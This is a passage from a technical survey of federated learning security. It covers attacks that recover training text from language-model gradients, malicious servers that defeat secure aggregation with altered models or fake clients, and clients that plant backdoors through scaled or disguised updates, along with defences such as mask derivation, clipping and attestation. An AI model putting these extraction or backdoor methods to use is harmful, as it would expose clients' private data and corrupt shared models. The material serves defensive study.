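The attacker needs the broadcast models from before and after one round, its own gradient, the number of clients and the server's learning rate. It also needs the model's design and tokenizer, which every client has. The number of clients and the learning rate may not be essential, because the attack estimates each sentence's scale anyway. A client could therefore probably leave its own sentences in the average and subtract them like any others.

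The type of model matters more. GPT-2, Llama and Mistral use sequential blocks, in which the first feed-forward layer already contains information from neighbouring tokens. A reduced version of the attack accepted 57 sentences across all the GPT-2 tests, and 38 of them were correct. On Mistral-7B, it recovered 7 of 32 film reviews. The high recovery rates therefore do not apply to the designs that most organisations would use today.

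Shrikanth and colleagues tried 20 FedAvg configurations with different learning rates and numbers of local steps, and recovery was the same in all of them. This is surprising because the attack compares gradients at the broadcast parameters with a tolerance of 0.005, and the parameters change at every local step. Small learning rates could explain the result, since successive gradients would then be nearly the same. *DAGER* was more sensitive to the learning rate. In a test with ten local passes over 16 film reviews, its word overlap fell from 95 to 84 percent when the rate rose from 0.0001 to 0.0005.

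Shrikanth and colleagues did not test client sampling. The attacker needs a second broadcast for the subtraction and may miss it if the server does not select the attacker for the next round. Members of a small consortium do not have this problem.

The paper does not cover compressed uploads. It shows that recovery still works when the attacker's graphics processor uses a faster, less precise form of multiplication, but this introduces much less error than dropping or coarsely rounding most of the update. Because the attack tolerates only small errors, heavy compression would probably require a different method of checking candidates.

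The experiments cover only full fine-tuning, not low-rank adapters (LoRA). The attack uses the gradients of the input embeddings, the output layer and the first feed-forward layer. LoRA normally freezes all three, so the attack would not work in its present form.

Clipping did not affect the attack, as expected, because the attack estimates the scale itself. Adding Gaussian noise to the shared gradient reduced exact recovery from 100 sentences to zero at every noise level tested. The current attack is therefore fragile, but a later attack may tolerate noise, so this result does not show that a small amount of noise is safe.

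The server's update rule can also interfere with the attack. The attack recovered 101 of 128 sentences when the server used size-weighted averaging, but none when it used FedAdam, which rescales each parameter's change separately. Shrikanth and colleagues caution that an attack designed for FedAdam might do better.

### Why secure aggregation does not stop it

The attack works just as well under secure aggregation, because the client uses only the broadcast models. A curious server could also run it on the sum that the protocol reveals.

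Secure aggregation does make it harder to tell who wrote a recovered sentence, although an email signature may identify the author. It also prevents the server from attacking a single client's batch, which would be smaller and easier to attack. In practice, secure aggregation rounds the updates to whole numbers before masking them, and coarse rounding might disrupt this attack as a side effect, but designers should not count on that.

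The sum itself offers more protection when more text goes into it. If 1,000 phones each trained on ten messages of 16 tokens, the sum would cover 160,000 tokens. That is more than twice the largest number in the experiments, at which recovery was already approaching zero. Four law firms that each train on a few dozen short sentences would have much less protection. Applying differential privacy to the aggregate would limit what an attacker could learn from the broadcast with any attack, including ones not yet invented.

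### TIGER: tolerating noise in one client's gradient

A server that can read a single client's upload avoids the problem of mixed updates. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) presents a noise-tolerant version of the span test for an honest-but-curious server.

In the three-dimensional example, noise tilts the plane slightly, so "rent" might lie 0.05 away from it. *DAGER* rejects "rent" as too far away, even though "cat" is more than ten times further. TIGER instead uses the distance to guide a search. It starts with random embeddings, moves them closer to the spans of the first 15 layers, and then picks the nearest real tokens. The server must know the number of sequences and their lengths.

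Kalikman and colleagues tested this on Gemma-3-4B with sequences of 16 tokens. The table gives the percentage of word overlap with the originals, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each number in the gradient.

| σ | *DAGER*, 1 sequence | TIGER, 1 sequence | TIGER, 8 sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 98.8 | 92.2 |
| 0.00001 | 0 | 97.4 | 83.9 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 94.1 | 27.8 |
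| 0.001 | 0 | 71.1 | 19.4 |

Rounding the gradients to 16 bits likewise reduced *DAGER*'s score to zero, while TIGER's fell only from 99.1 to 94.5 percent on batches of four. Part of the difference may arise because Kalikman and colleagues kept *DAGER*'s first-layer threshold at its original value, which was meant for nearly exact gradients.

The TIGER paper describes these reconstructions as the first to succeed under differential privacy, but the tests add noise without clipping, so they do not establish any value of ε. In a separate test, fine-tuning accuracy hardly changed until σ exceeded 0.01, ten times the strongest noise in the attack experiments. A client might therefore be able to add enough noise to stop TIGER without losing much accuracy. TIGER also becomes ineffective as the number of tokens approaches the hidden dimension, so it would not help an attacking client that sees only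 an average over many tokens.

### MineGrad: reading text from low-rank adapters

LoRA makes the span test harder because it replaces large gradients with narrow ones. The test then works only if the batch has no more tokens than the *rank*, the width of the added matrices. *DAGER* reached 94 to 95 percent overlap with a rank of 256, but *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) cites a typical range of 1 to 64. At those ranks, even a few sentences could exceed the limit.

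Their attack avoids the limit by having a malicious server supply both the frozen pretrained model and the adapters. The server sets the frozen layers to pass the token embeddings through almost unchanged. It gives each position in the text two very large values, 100 and −100, in two coordinates reserved for that position. It sets the adapters so that each column of their gradient weights every token by the product of the token's values in one position's two coordinates. This product has a magnitude of about 10,000 for the token at that position and at most about 1 for the others. The column is therefore almost exactly that token's embedding multiplied by a factor the server knows.

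Each layer reveals as many tokens as its rank, and the server can use several layers. With a rank of 4, four layers were enough to recover 16-token texts almost perfectly from RoBERTa-base, a language model for tasks such as classification. The attack recovered about 98 to 100 percent of the tokens in batches of 8 texts and 42 to 52 percent in batches of 64. It also works on images, because it does not have to search a vocabulary.

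The altered model is useless for its real task, but the server needs only one round. Sami and colleagues argue that users may not notice because they rarely verify a downloaded model and training runs in the background. Organisations that start from the same published model could detect the change by comparing the cryptographic hash of the model they receive with the publisher's before training. They would also have to check the adapters, which the server sends again in every round.

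## A malicious server sends altered models to isolate one client's update

Many server attacks require an individual client's update. Secure aggregation hides it by revealing only the sum of all the updates, but a malicious server can get around this without breaking any cryptography. It sends different models to different clients, chosen so that every update except one is zero and the sum equals the remaining client's update.

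### How the masks cancel

In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) designed the protocol for phones, which often lose their connection and can communicate only through the server. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. They use whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock, so a masked update is equally likely to be any number in that range.

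Suppose three clients, A, B and C, each have a one-parameter update, and the numbers wrap around at 100. A and B share the mask 61, A and C share 35, and B and C share 88.

| Client | Update | Masks | Sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | + 61 + 35 | 8 |
| B | 7 | − 61 + 88 | 34 |
| C | 20 | − 35 − 88 | 97 |

A's total is 108, which wraps around to 8, and C's is −103, which wraps around to 97. The three numbers add up to 139, or 39 after wrapping, which is the sum of the true updates. The server cannot infer anything about A's update from the 8 alone, because any update could have produced it with the right masks.

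A real update needs a mask for each parameter, and exchanging all those masks would take a lot of data. Each pair of clients therefore agrees only on a short secret seed, using a key exchange whose messages the server can relay but not exploit. Both clients then expand the seed into the same long list of masks. With 1,024 clients and about a million 16-bit parameters per update, each client transfers 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection.

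If C loses its connection after A and B have sent their numbers, the masks they share with C stay in the sum. To prepare for this, each client splits its secret key into shares and gives one to every other client. A threshold number of shares is enough to reconstruct the key, and fewer reveal nothing about it. When C drops out, the others send the server their shares of C's key, and the server recomputes C's masks and removes them.

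But C's upload may only be late, and the server could then unmask it when it arrives. Each client therefore adds a second, individual mask and shares its seed in the same way. For each client, the others help the server remove either the pairwise masks, if that client dropped out, or the individual mask, if it did not, but never both.

A malicious server could try to get both by telling some clients that C dropped out and others that it did not. To prevent this, the version of Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol for malicious servers has clients sign the list of survivors and compare signatures. It also requires a trusted directory of the clients' public keys. If the threshold is above two-thirds of the clients, a server that colludes with just under a third of them can learn only sums that include at least a third of all clients.

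### Making everyone else's update zero

*Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) showed how a server can reduce a securely aggregated sum of updates to one client's update. In the paper's *gradient suppression* attack, the server sends the target the normal model and everyone else a model altered to produce zero gradients.

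The attack exploits the fact that a ReLU neuron gets no gradient from a record that makes its value negative. If the server sets a neuron's weights to zero and its bias to −1, the neuron computes

z = 0 × x₁ + 0 × x₂ − 1 = −1

for every input, so its weights and bias never receive a gradient. In a plain ReLU network, the server only has to do this to the first layer and set the later biases to zero or below. If the network has normalisation layers, it can set their scale and shift parameters to zero instead.

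The last layer usually has no ReLU, so its biases still receive a gradient. An image classifier with 1,000 classes has 1,000 of these biases among perhaps 25 million parameters, and the server can ignore them when it attacks the target's update.

If the server sends the altered model to A and B, their updates are zero. They add their masks as before, so A sends 96 and B sends 27, while C still sends 97. The total is 220, which wraps around to 20, C's exact update. Extra local training does not protect C, because A and B get a zero gradient at every step, so their updates stay zero. The server can then try gradient inversion on C's update as if there were no secure aggregation.

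The number of clients makes no difference, because every client except the target contributes an update of zero. Pasquini and colleagues derive this from the arithmetic, and their main experiments vary the batch size instead of the number of users. An earlier attack by Lam and colleagues was much more limited. It separated the updates by comparing many rounds, and it required the server to know who had joined each round and to send the same model every time, and the clients to train on the same data throughout. Gradient suppression takes one round per target, and the server can train the model normally between those rounds.

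Clients that receive the altered model can easily detect it, because their whole gradient is zero, which almost never happens in honest training. If they refuse to upload, too few clients remain for the server to remove the masks. The target cannot detect the attack because it receives a normal model.

The server can also make the attack less obvious by sending a well-trained model to the other clients and an untrained one to the target. The well-trained model produces small gradients, so the target's update makes up most of the sum, but the server can no longer recover that update exactly.

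### Testing for one record with two parameters

The *canary-gradient attack*, also by Pasquini and colleagues, is harder to detect. It reveals whether the target's batch contains a record with a given property, such as being a particular photograph.

The server picks one channel of a normalisation layer near the end of the network. The channel has a scale and a shift parameter, and its output feeds into a ReLU. Using similar images of its own, the server trains the earlier layers so that the channel's value is positive for the photograph and negative for everything else. The two parameters then have a non-zero gradient only if the photograph is in the batch. In the copies for the other clients, the server sets both parameters to zero, so their gradients are always zero. If the sum of the updates is non-zero for these parameters, the target probably trained on the photograph.

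Pasquini and colleagues tested the attack on ResNet-20, a small image classifier in which the two parameters make up 0.0007 percent of the total. The attack detected the photograph every time it was in the batch. Overall accuracy was about 99 percent for batches of up to 128 images and stayed above 96 percent in the worst configuration. The attack worked even when the server's own images came from a different dataset.

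All the errors were false alarms, often caused by images that resembled the photograph. Each batch was tested once with the photograph and once without it, so 99 percent accuracy means a false alarm in about 2 percent of the batches without it. If only one in a hundred of the photographs a server tests for were in the batch, the server would get about two false alarms for each correct detection.

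The other clients have little chance of noticing two zero gradients, because many parameters receive no gradient in ordinary training, especially towards the end.

### Why the cryptography still holds

Both attacks would work just as well if a trusted third party added up the updates and gave the server only the total. The proofs by Bonawitz and colleagues cover a server that sends false messages during the protocol, but they treat each client's update as a given input. In federated learning, the server can influence the updates because it supplies the model, and the protocol does not guarantee that all clients receive the same one. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* likewise attributes the problem to incorrect use of secure aggregation and a lack of parameter validation.

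Differential privacy does not help if the server is supposed to add the noise, because a malicious server can leave it out. If each client instead adds a share of the noise before masking, A and B still contribute their shares when their updates are zero. The formal limit on what the sum reveals about C therefore still holds, but the server knows that anything it learns comes from C.

### Deriving the masks from the model

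Pasquini and colleagues proposed making the masks depend on the model that each client received. Ma, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Flamingo*, adapted the idea to their own secure aggregation system, which lets clients reuse their secrets over many rounds. Each client computes a *hash* of its model, a short string that changes completely if any parameter changes, and combines it with the shared seed:

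mask = G(s, H(M))

Here, s is the secret seed that the two clients share for the round, H(M) is the hash of the model, and G is the generator that expands s and H(M) into a list of masks. The masks cancel only if both clients received the same model.

Suppose the server again sends the altered model to A and B and the normal one to C. A and B still agree on 61. C has a different hash, so it computes 52 instead of 35 for its mask with A, and 17 instead of 88 for its mask with B. C therefore sends 20 − 52 − 17, which wraps around to 51. The server adds 96, 27 and 51 and gets 74. It cannot recover C's update from this total because C's masks no longer cancel those of A and B, and the server does not know what remains of them.

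The server could claim that A and B dropped out, which would let it reconstruct the masks they share with C. Flamingo prevents this by limiting how many clients, and how many of each client's partners, can be missing.

The defence needs no extra messages, but it does not alert the clients to the attack, so the server can keep trying. Clients could instead sign hashes of their models, compare them through the server, and stop if the hashes differ. This takes an extra exchange of messages, during which phones must stay online. In *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025), intermediate servers relay authentication codes for the global model, and a client stops if the codes differ.

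The hash must also cover everything in the broadcast that affects training. If it covered only the parameters, the server could send everyone the same model but tell A and B to train with a learning rate of zero. Their updates would again be zero, and all the masks would still cancel. Asynchronous systems cannot use this check in its simple form because their clients deliberately train on different versions of the model. Pasquini and colleagues leave that case as an open problem.

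### Sending the same crafted model to everyone

If the server sends one crafted model to all clients, the hashes match and the masks cancel. *Robbing the Fed*, a 2021 paper by Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, describes such an attack. The server places a fully connected layer with ReLUs at the start of the network and sets the neurons' thresholds to separate the records by some property, such as an image's brightness. Diana and colleagues' attack on tabular data divides the records in a similar way.

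The sum acts like the gradient of one large batch, so with 100 clients and ten records each, the server has to separate 1,000 records. At about that batch size, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's crafted models recovered fewer than half of the images. Adding clients therefore gives some protection against a crafted model, but none against gradient suppression. If the server put a canary in every client's model, the sum would also reveal only that some client has the photograph, not which one.

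Pasquini and colleagues consider the *Robbing the Fed* attack impractical because the server needs to know how the clients' data are distributed and must add an unusual layer to the model. Both objections have become weaker. The attack by Diana and colleagues needs only the range of each column, and networks for tabular data normally start with a fully connected layer. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) tested a malicious server that plants backdoors, or hidden faulty behaviour, in a question-answering language model without having any data of its own. The server could still extract information about the clients' data from the sum of their updates alone.

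*Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) proposes a stricter rule, under which the server learns a parameter's sum only if at least a set number of honest clients contributed non-zero values. This stops gradient suppression even if the server alters the models, because only the target sends non-zero values. It also hides the updates to any neuron that responds only to one client's records.

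The rule alone does not stop an attack that subtracts neighbouring neurons. If 50 clients have records above one threshold and 49 have records above the next, the server may see both sums, and their difference exposes the one record between the two thresholds.

The protocol also has to reveal which parameters are non-zero in each client's update. In a language model, this information can show which words a person typed, a leak that McMahan and colleagues described in 2016. It would also reveal the result of a canary attack, because the server only needs to check whether the target's two parameters received a gradient.

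### Filling the round with fake clients

A malicious server can also isolate a client's update without altering the model, by filling the rest of the round with clients it controls. If the server's operator runs A and B, it can subtract their known updates from the sum of 39 to get C's update, 20. Deriving the masks from the model's hash does not prevent this, because all three clients received the same model.

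Bonawitz and colleagues require a trusted directory of public keys partly for this reason. Without one, the server could simulate every other client for one victim, collect all the shares of the victim's keys and remove the masks from the victim's update. The directory prevents the server from posing as an existing client, but it prevents the server from registering invented clients only if its operator checks that each applicant is real.

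Gilbert (2022), in *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need*, argues that clients who distrust the server have little reason to trust the directory, because the server's operator could bribe or impersonate the third party that runs it. Gilbert instead proposes that each client add noise to its own update, with more noise when more clients take part, because averaging then cancels more of it. Each client would need a trustworthy count of the participants, since the server could otherwise understate the number to get less noise.

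Fake clients also weaken systems in which each client adds only a share of the noise. For example, if 100 clients are each meant to add a hundredth of the required variance, but 99 are fake and add nothing, the noise protecting the real client has only a tenth of the required standard deviation.

Flamingo prevents the server from choosing the participants. All parties receive the same random seed from a trusted public source, and a fixed formula uses it to select the clients for each round. Every client can run the formula and check which others should take part. If the server controls a fifth of the registered clients, a round of 100 will contain about 80 that it doesn't control.

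The list of registered clients must be final before anyone knows the seed. Otherwise, the operator could work out which identities the formula will select and register those. Random selection does not limit how many fake clients the operator registers. If ten million fake phones join one million real ones, a round of 100 will contain about nine real phones. Hospitals in a small consortium can keep out fake clients more easily by verifying each other's public keys in person.

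### Checking what the server broadcasts

Clients can also examine the model before they train on it. *Hear No Evil* (2025) argues that crafted models contain detectable traces because the server designed them to extract data rather than make accurate predictions. A client that detects these traces can stop before it trains on the model or exposes any data. But a client that joins only once has no earlier model for comparison, and an attacker who knows the test can design a model to pass it.

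The paper also says that commonly used differential privacy is ineffective against SEER, an attack by a malicious server. This can be true only if the guarantee is weak or the client doesn't control the noise, because when a client clips its own update and adds its own noise, the resulting guarantee holds even if the server crafted the model.

A more reliable approach is to check how the server arrived at the model. In systems with *verifiable aggregation*, clients receive the aggregate with a proof that the server added it up correctly, then update the old parameters themselves, so the server can't substitute a crafted model between rounds. But the server still supplies the first model, and a phone that joins in round 400 has to get the current parameters from someone it trusts. *When the Aggregator Cheats* suggests ELSA, a protocol that checks the aggregation, but notes that such cryptography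 still has high overhead for language models with billions of parameters.

*Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (2025) divides the server's work among three servers that hold secret shares of the updates. Each server computes the new model and sends its hash to the other two, and the protocol stops if the hashes differ. This detects a single server that tampers with the sum, but colluding servers could still cheat. A client would also need to check that the model it downloads matches the hash the servers agreed on.

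A public log could provide that confirmation. Ma and colleagues suggest such logs for the clients' public keys, so that the server cannot show different keys to different clients. If the server also had to publish one hash of each round's broadcast model, clients could reject any model that didn't match it, and auditors could ask to examine the published model. Auditors might still find a crafted model only after clients had trained on it. To avoid this, they could inspect each model before its release, or the server could use attested hardware to prove which program had produced it.

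## A client replaces the global model through its upload

A malicious client can change how the global model behaves by uploading arbitrary numbers. This is called *model poisoning*. An *untargeted* attack makes the model less accurate. A *backdoor* makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer to certain inputs without changing its other answers, so ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal it. Unlike an evasion attack, which has to alter each input, a backdoor can work on unaltered inputs, such as any photograph of a green car.

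Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) showed in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that one client can replace the whole global model with its own in a single round. They call this *model replacement*.

### Solving for the upload

The attacker takes the broadcast model G and trains it on ordinary data mixed with backdoor examples, such as green cars labelled as birds. The result, X, performs both the main task and the hidden one. If the attacker uploaded X as it is, averaging would dilute the backdoor, so it works backwards from the server's rule:

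G′ = G + (η/n) Σ (L_i − G)

The sum runs over the local models L_i of the clients in the round, and G′ is the next global model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues define n as the total number of clients in the system, whether or not they take part in the round, and scale the server's learning rate η to match. Setting G′ = X and solving for the attacker's own model L gives

L = (n/η)(X − G) + G − Σ_others (L_i − G)

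The attacker does not know the last sum. But once the model has nearly converged, the honest updates point in different directions and mostly cancel, so the attacker can leave the sum out:

L ≈ (n/η)(X − G) + G

In other words, it multiplies its change by the same factor by which the server will shrink it.

Suppose all ten clients take part and the server averages their models equally, so n/η = 10. The model has one parameter, with G = 1.00 and X = 1.30. The attacker uploads 10 × 0.30 + 1.00 = 4.00, an update of +3.00. If the nine honest updates add up to +0.05, the new model is 1.00 + 3.05/10 = 1.305, almost exactly X. Without the scaling, the new model would have been 1.035. If each honest client instead contributed +0.20, as might happen early in training, the scaled upload would make the model overshoot to 1.48.

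The attack requires the attacker to know G. Training from G keeps X good at the main task, and the scaled change moves the global model to X only if the attacker measures it from the model the server currently holds. If the attacker had only an old copy with the value 0.90, it would upload 10 × 0.40 + 0.90 = 4.90, and the new model would be 1.395. Nearly the whole gap of 0.10 between the old copy and G becomes an error in the result. In a real network, this would happen to millions of parameters at once and could ruin the model. A selected client does not have this problem, because the server has just sent it G.

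An attacker that doesn't know n and η can raise the scaling factor each time it takes part and test the next broadcast model for the backdoor. In an experiment where the correct factor was 100, smaller factors also gave high backdoor accuracy, and larger ones did not break the main task.

### One upload plants a lasting backdoor

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the attack on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and on a model that predicts the next word in Reddit posts. They compared it with *data poisoning*, in which malicious clients train as instructed but on backdoor examples.

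| | CIFAR-10 | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Clients in total | 100 | 83,293 |
| Clients per round | 10 | 100 |
| Backdoor | Certain cars become "bird" | A chosen word completes a trigger sentence |
| Backdoor accuracy after one malicious upload | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| Attackers in the repeated attack | 1% | 0.01% |
| Attackers that data poisoning needs for a similar effect | 20% | 2.5% |

The single upload did not affect accuracy on the main task in either experiment. For CIFAR-10, the attacker's backdoor targeted green cars, cars with racing stripes, or cars in front of a striped wall. The test for each used 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of only three photographs, so it is weak evidence of how reliably the backdoor would work on new cars of the same kind.

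On Reddit, an attacker controlling 0.01 percent of the clients, or eight people, achieved an average backdoor accuracy of 50 percent over 100 rounds. The server would select one of the eight only about once in that time, so the attack depends on the backdoor lasting through rounds in which none of them is selected. The comparison with data poisoning is less certain, because the results section gives the share of clients it needs to match this accuracy as 2.5 percent, or about 2,000 clients, while the introduction gives 400.

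A backdoor fades sooner if honest clients have similar data, because their training overwrites it. The backdoor for green cars faded sooner than the one for striped walls. A backdoor that completed the common phrase "like driving" with "Jeep" was among the weakest but still worked for more than 20 rounds. In early rounds, honest updates are large and soon erase a backdoor, while backdoors planted after 1,000 rounds tended to last a long time. One upload could also carry ten backdoors, each at least 90 percent accurate, while reducing main-task accuracy by less than 1 percent.

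### Making the update look ordinary

An update ten or a hundred times larger than it should be is easy to spot if the server checks for it. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) studies a server that adds each client's update to the global model separately, measures the resulting accuracy, and also compares the distances between updates.

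Their attacker was one of ten clients that trained a classifier on the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST, and it wanted the model to label one particular sandal as a sneaker. Scaling up the update achieved this within a few rounds, but the attacker's model failed the accuracy check every time. The attacker then minimised a sum of three terms:

λ L(sandal as sneaker) + L(own data) + ρ ‖δ − δ̄‖

The false label gets a large weight λ, here 10. Minimizing the error on the attacker's own data keeps its model accurate, and the last term keeps its update δ close to δ̄, the honest clients' combined update from the previous round. The attacker computes δ̄ by subtracting its own contribution from the difference between two broadcasts.

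A server that tolerated a 10 percent drop in accuracy accepted this attacker's update in 10 of 15 rounds. Another version of the attack took ten steps to make the update look ordinary for every step towards the false label, and it passed both checks in almost every round. The attacker also used earlier broadcasts to predict the other clients' next updates. Adding this prediction to the plain scaling attack raised the model's confidence in the false label from 0.63 to 0.82 in the second round.

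A single sandal is an easier target than all green cars, but the honest clients in this experiment had similar data, which should make an unusual update easier to notice. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also add a penalty to the attacker's training for whatever the server's detector measures. They argue that real clients' updates differ so much that a detector strict enough to catch the attacker would also reject honest clients with unusual data.

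*SMTFL* (Zhao, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a newer detector, combines the updates of three clients at a time and checks whether each group harms the global model. It removes clients that repeatedly appear in harmful groups. In the reported experiments, it identified over 95 percent of malicious clients and wrongly flagged at most 5 percent of honest ones. But the attackers in those experiments tried to damage the model in every round. A backdoor that leaves ordinary accuracy intact would be hard for this test to detect.

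### Limiting the length of each update

Norm clipping, the first step of differential privacy, doesn't require the server to judge who is malicious. If it clips updates to a bound of 0.2 in the ten-client example, the attacker's +3.00 becomes +0.2 and moves the model by only 0.02.

In *RoFL*, Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) tested how well limiting the norm of each client's update prevents backdoors, with one attacker among 30 or 40 clients per round. A single upload planted the backdoor when there was no limit, but a suitable limit stopped the attack, even when the attacker knew the limit and designed its update around it.

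An attacker that took part in every round could still succeed if it chose rare inputs. It trained a digit classifier to label European-style sevens as ones, with 50 percent success after 75 rounds. On CIFAR-10, it took 500 rounds to reach the same success rate in getting Southwest Airlines planes classified as trucks. With common inputs, such as ordinary sevens, its success rate stayed below 10 percent throughout.

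Honest clients correct the model on common inputs but have few examples of rare ones. An attacker can exploit this by adding an artificial pattern of pixels to a common input to make it rare, and this made the attack work again. The attacker can also succeed without tampering with its update, by training as instructed on mislabelled examples. Lycklama and colleagues conclude that clipping can't stop these attacks without also preventing the model from learning rare but genuine cases.

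The bound must limit how far an attacker can scale its update without slowing honest clients' learning too much. Updates shrink as training converges, so a bound that was right at the start becomes too loose. Lycklama and colleagues set it to 1.5 times the median length of the clients' updates in each round. The defence also weakens as the attackers' share of the clients grows. When they made up 27 percent of each round, even the backdoor for ordinary sevens succeeded more than 50 percent of the time.

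Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested clipping combined with the noise used in client-level differential privacy. With 1,000 clients in a round, 50 attackers could still plant some of their trigger sentences. Settings strict enough to stop the attackers greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its main task.

### Medians and distances

Other defences replace the average. The *coordinate-wise median* takes the middle value of the clients' updates for each parameter, and the *trimmed mean* drops the highest and lowest values before averaging. In the ten-client example, an update of +3.00 would have no more influence on the median than one of +0.50, as long as both values are above the other clients' updates.

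*Krum* compares whole updates by distance. In a round with n clients and at most f expected attackers, it adds up the distances from each update to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and adopts the update with the smallest total. Krum does not average, so a backdoored model needs no scaling. A backdoored model close to G also has a good chance of selection, because the honest updates are scattered around G. In the clothing experiment, Krum picked the attacker's update in 26 of 40 rounds. When the server aggregated with the median, an unscaled update made the model confident of the false label in 11 of 14 rounds.

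Both results are evidence against relying on the mathematical guarantees of these rules. The guarantees are about whether training converges, and an attacker planting a backdoor also wants it to converge.

Some of these rules also reduce accuracy when nobody attacks, because they ignore honest clients with unusual data. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compared them on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients. Averaging, norm clipping and the trimmed mean all reached 86.6 percent accuracy, the median reached 84.2, and Krum reached only 46.9. For the Reddit model, the median lowered accuracy from 19.3 to 16.2 percent. Krum is also bad for privacy because it adopts one client's update whole, so anyone who subtracts one broadcast model from the next obtains that update exactly.

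### Checking updates that the server cannot see

All these defences require the server to see individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. The server sees only the sum, so it cannot tell that one client contributed +3.00, compute a median, or work out afterwards who planted a backdoor. Asking clients to clip their own updates does not help, because the attacker will not comply.

RoFL, the system that Lycklama and colleagues built, resolves part of the conflict with cryptography:

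1. Each client sends a *commitment* to every number in its update. A commitment hides the number but prevents the client from changing it later.
2. The client adds a *zero-knowledge proof* that the committed update is within the bound. The proof reveals nothing else about the update.
3. The server rejects any client whose proof fails. It can add up the remaining commitments without opening them, and uses this to check that the masks cancel correctly.

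In the ten-client example, the attacker cannot produce a valid proof for +3.00 when the bound is 0.2. The server enforces the bound without learning whether the attacker's update was +0.2 or −0.1. Lycklama and colleagues chose length limits because proving compliance takes relatively little computation, while medians and similar rules would require far more computation on hidden data. The guarantee that the total is correct assumes an honest-but-curious server.

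Later systems prove similar or more demanding statements. *Armadillo* (2025) limits both the length of the update and its largest entry. In *ByzSFL* (2025), each client calculates the weight of its own update under FLTrust, an existing defence that uses the update's direction, and proves that the calculation is correct. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) has clients commit separately to the direction and the length of their updates. It also suggests special signatures to stop one client from submitting several times.

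This requires extra computation on the clients. According to *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026), practical systems therefore keep the statements simple. But an update can satisfy a length limit and still come from mislabelled data, so the slow backdoors on rare inputs pass every check of this kind.

### Attesting the training itself

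A client could instead prove that it ran the right training program. *ExclaveFL* (Guo, Vaswani and colleagues, 2024) proposes doing this with *exclaves*, a variant of the trusted execution environment that prevents tampering but does not keep data confidential. The paper argues that most known attacks on this hardware steal secrets from its memory, and an exclave stores no secrets there.

ExclaveFL runs each step, such as local training or aggregation, in its own exclave. The hardware signs a statement containing hashes of the program, its inputs and its outputs. For local training, the inputs include the broadcast model and the client's dataset, and the dataset's hash serves as a commitment to it. The participants post these statements to a public log, and after training an auditor links each step's outputs to the next step's inputs.

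Suppose the attacker in the ten-client example trains X = 1.30 in the exclave and scales it to 4.00 outside. The model that reaches the aggregation step then has a different hash from the training step's output, so the auditor finds a missing link. If the attacker builds the scaling into the program, the program's hash is not on the approved list. If the attacker trains on different data in a later round, the dataset's hash changes.

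A client that puts mislabelled green cars into its dataset before committing to it can still pass the audit, because the hash shows only that the data has not changed since. The participants could require an attested step that removes outliers, but it would face the same difficulty as any detector. The audit also takes place after training, when people may already have used a backdoored model.

Unlike the server-side checks, attestation does not require anyone to read the updates. ExclaveFL protects them with noise, but masking could presumably run as another attested step. Training took up to 9 percent longer in the tests. No processor supports exclaves yet, so the tests used AMD's existing hardware for protected virtual machines as a stand-in. The design is meant for organisations with servers, not for phones.

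### How many clients can an attacker control?

Research on untargeted attacks has usually assumed that 20 to 50 percent of clients are malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of them at Google, argue that this makes no sense for a system like Gboard. Gboard has about a billion installations, so 25 percent would be 250 million phones. They consider 0.1 percent realistic for data poisoning and 0.01 percent for model poisoning, which requires breaking into the device.

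The table gives their results at these shares as the model's highest accuracy, in percent, with plain averaging and no defence. FEMNIST contains handwritten characters, and Purchase contains shopping records.

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

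These figures come from the paper's introduction, but its results section reports a loss on FEMNIST of about 5 points for data poisoning and 2 for model poisoning. With norm clipping, the loss was at most 1 point at these shares of malicious clients, and below 1 point in most settings even when the share was 1 percent. The paper therefore concludes that there is little need for more elaborate defences.

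The argument covers only untargeted attacks, where the attacker has to keep damaging the model because honest clients keep repairing it. Plain averaging withstands these attacks because most rounds include no attacker. If the server selects 50 clients per round and 0.01 percent of all clients are malicious, it selects an attacker about once in 200 rounds. That is rare enough to limit untargeted damage, but a backdoor may need only one round. With 5,000 clients per round and the same malicious share, an attacker would appear in about two rounds out of five.

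Clipping forces the attacker to take part repeatedly, which Lycklama and colleagues estimate would require controlling more than 1 percent of all clients. For phones, this supports relying on clipping against most backdoors, but not going without a defense. Even the realistic share of 0.01 percent would mean 100,000 phones on Gboard, which would cost $2.5 million at the paper's price of $25 each.

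In a consortium of ten hospitals, one malicious member makes up 10 percent of the clients and takes part in every round, which is what the slow attack on rare inputs requires. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning unlikely in such a consortium because the members have contracts and professionally maintained software. Their judgement concerns motive and opportunity, and they did not test how much damage such a member could do.

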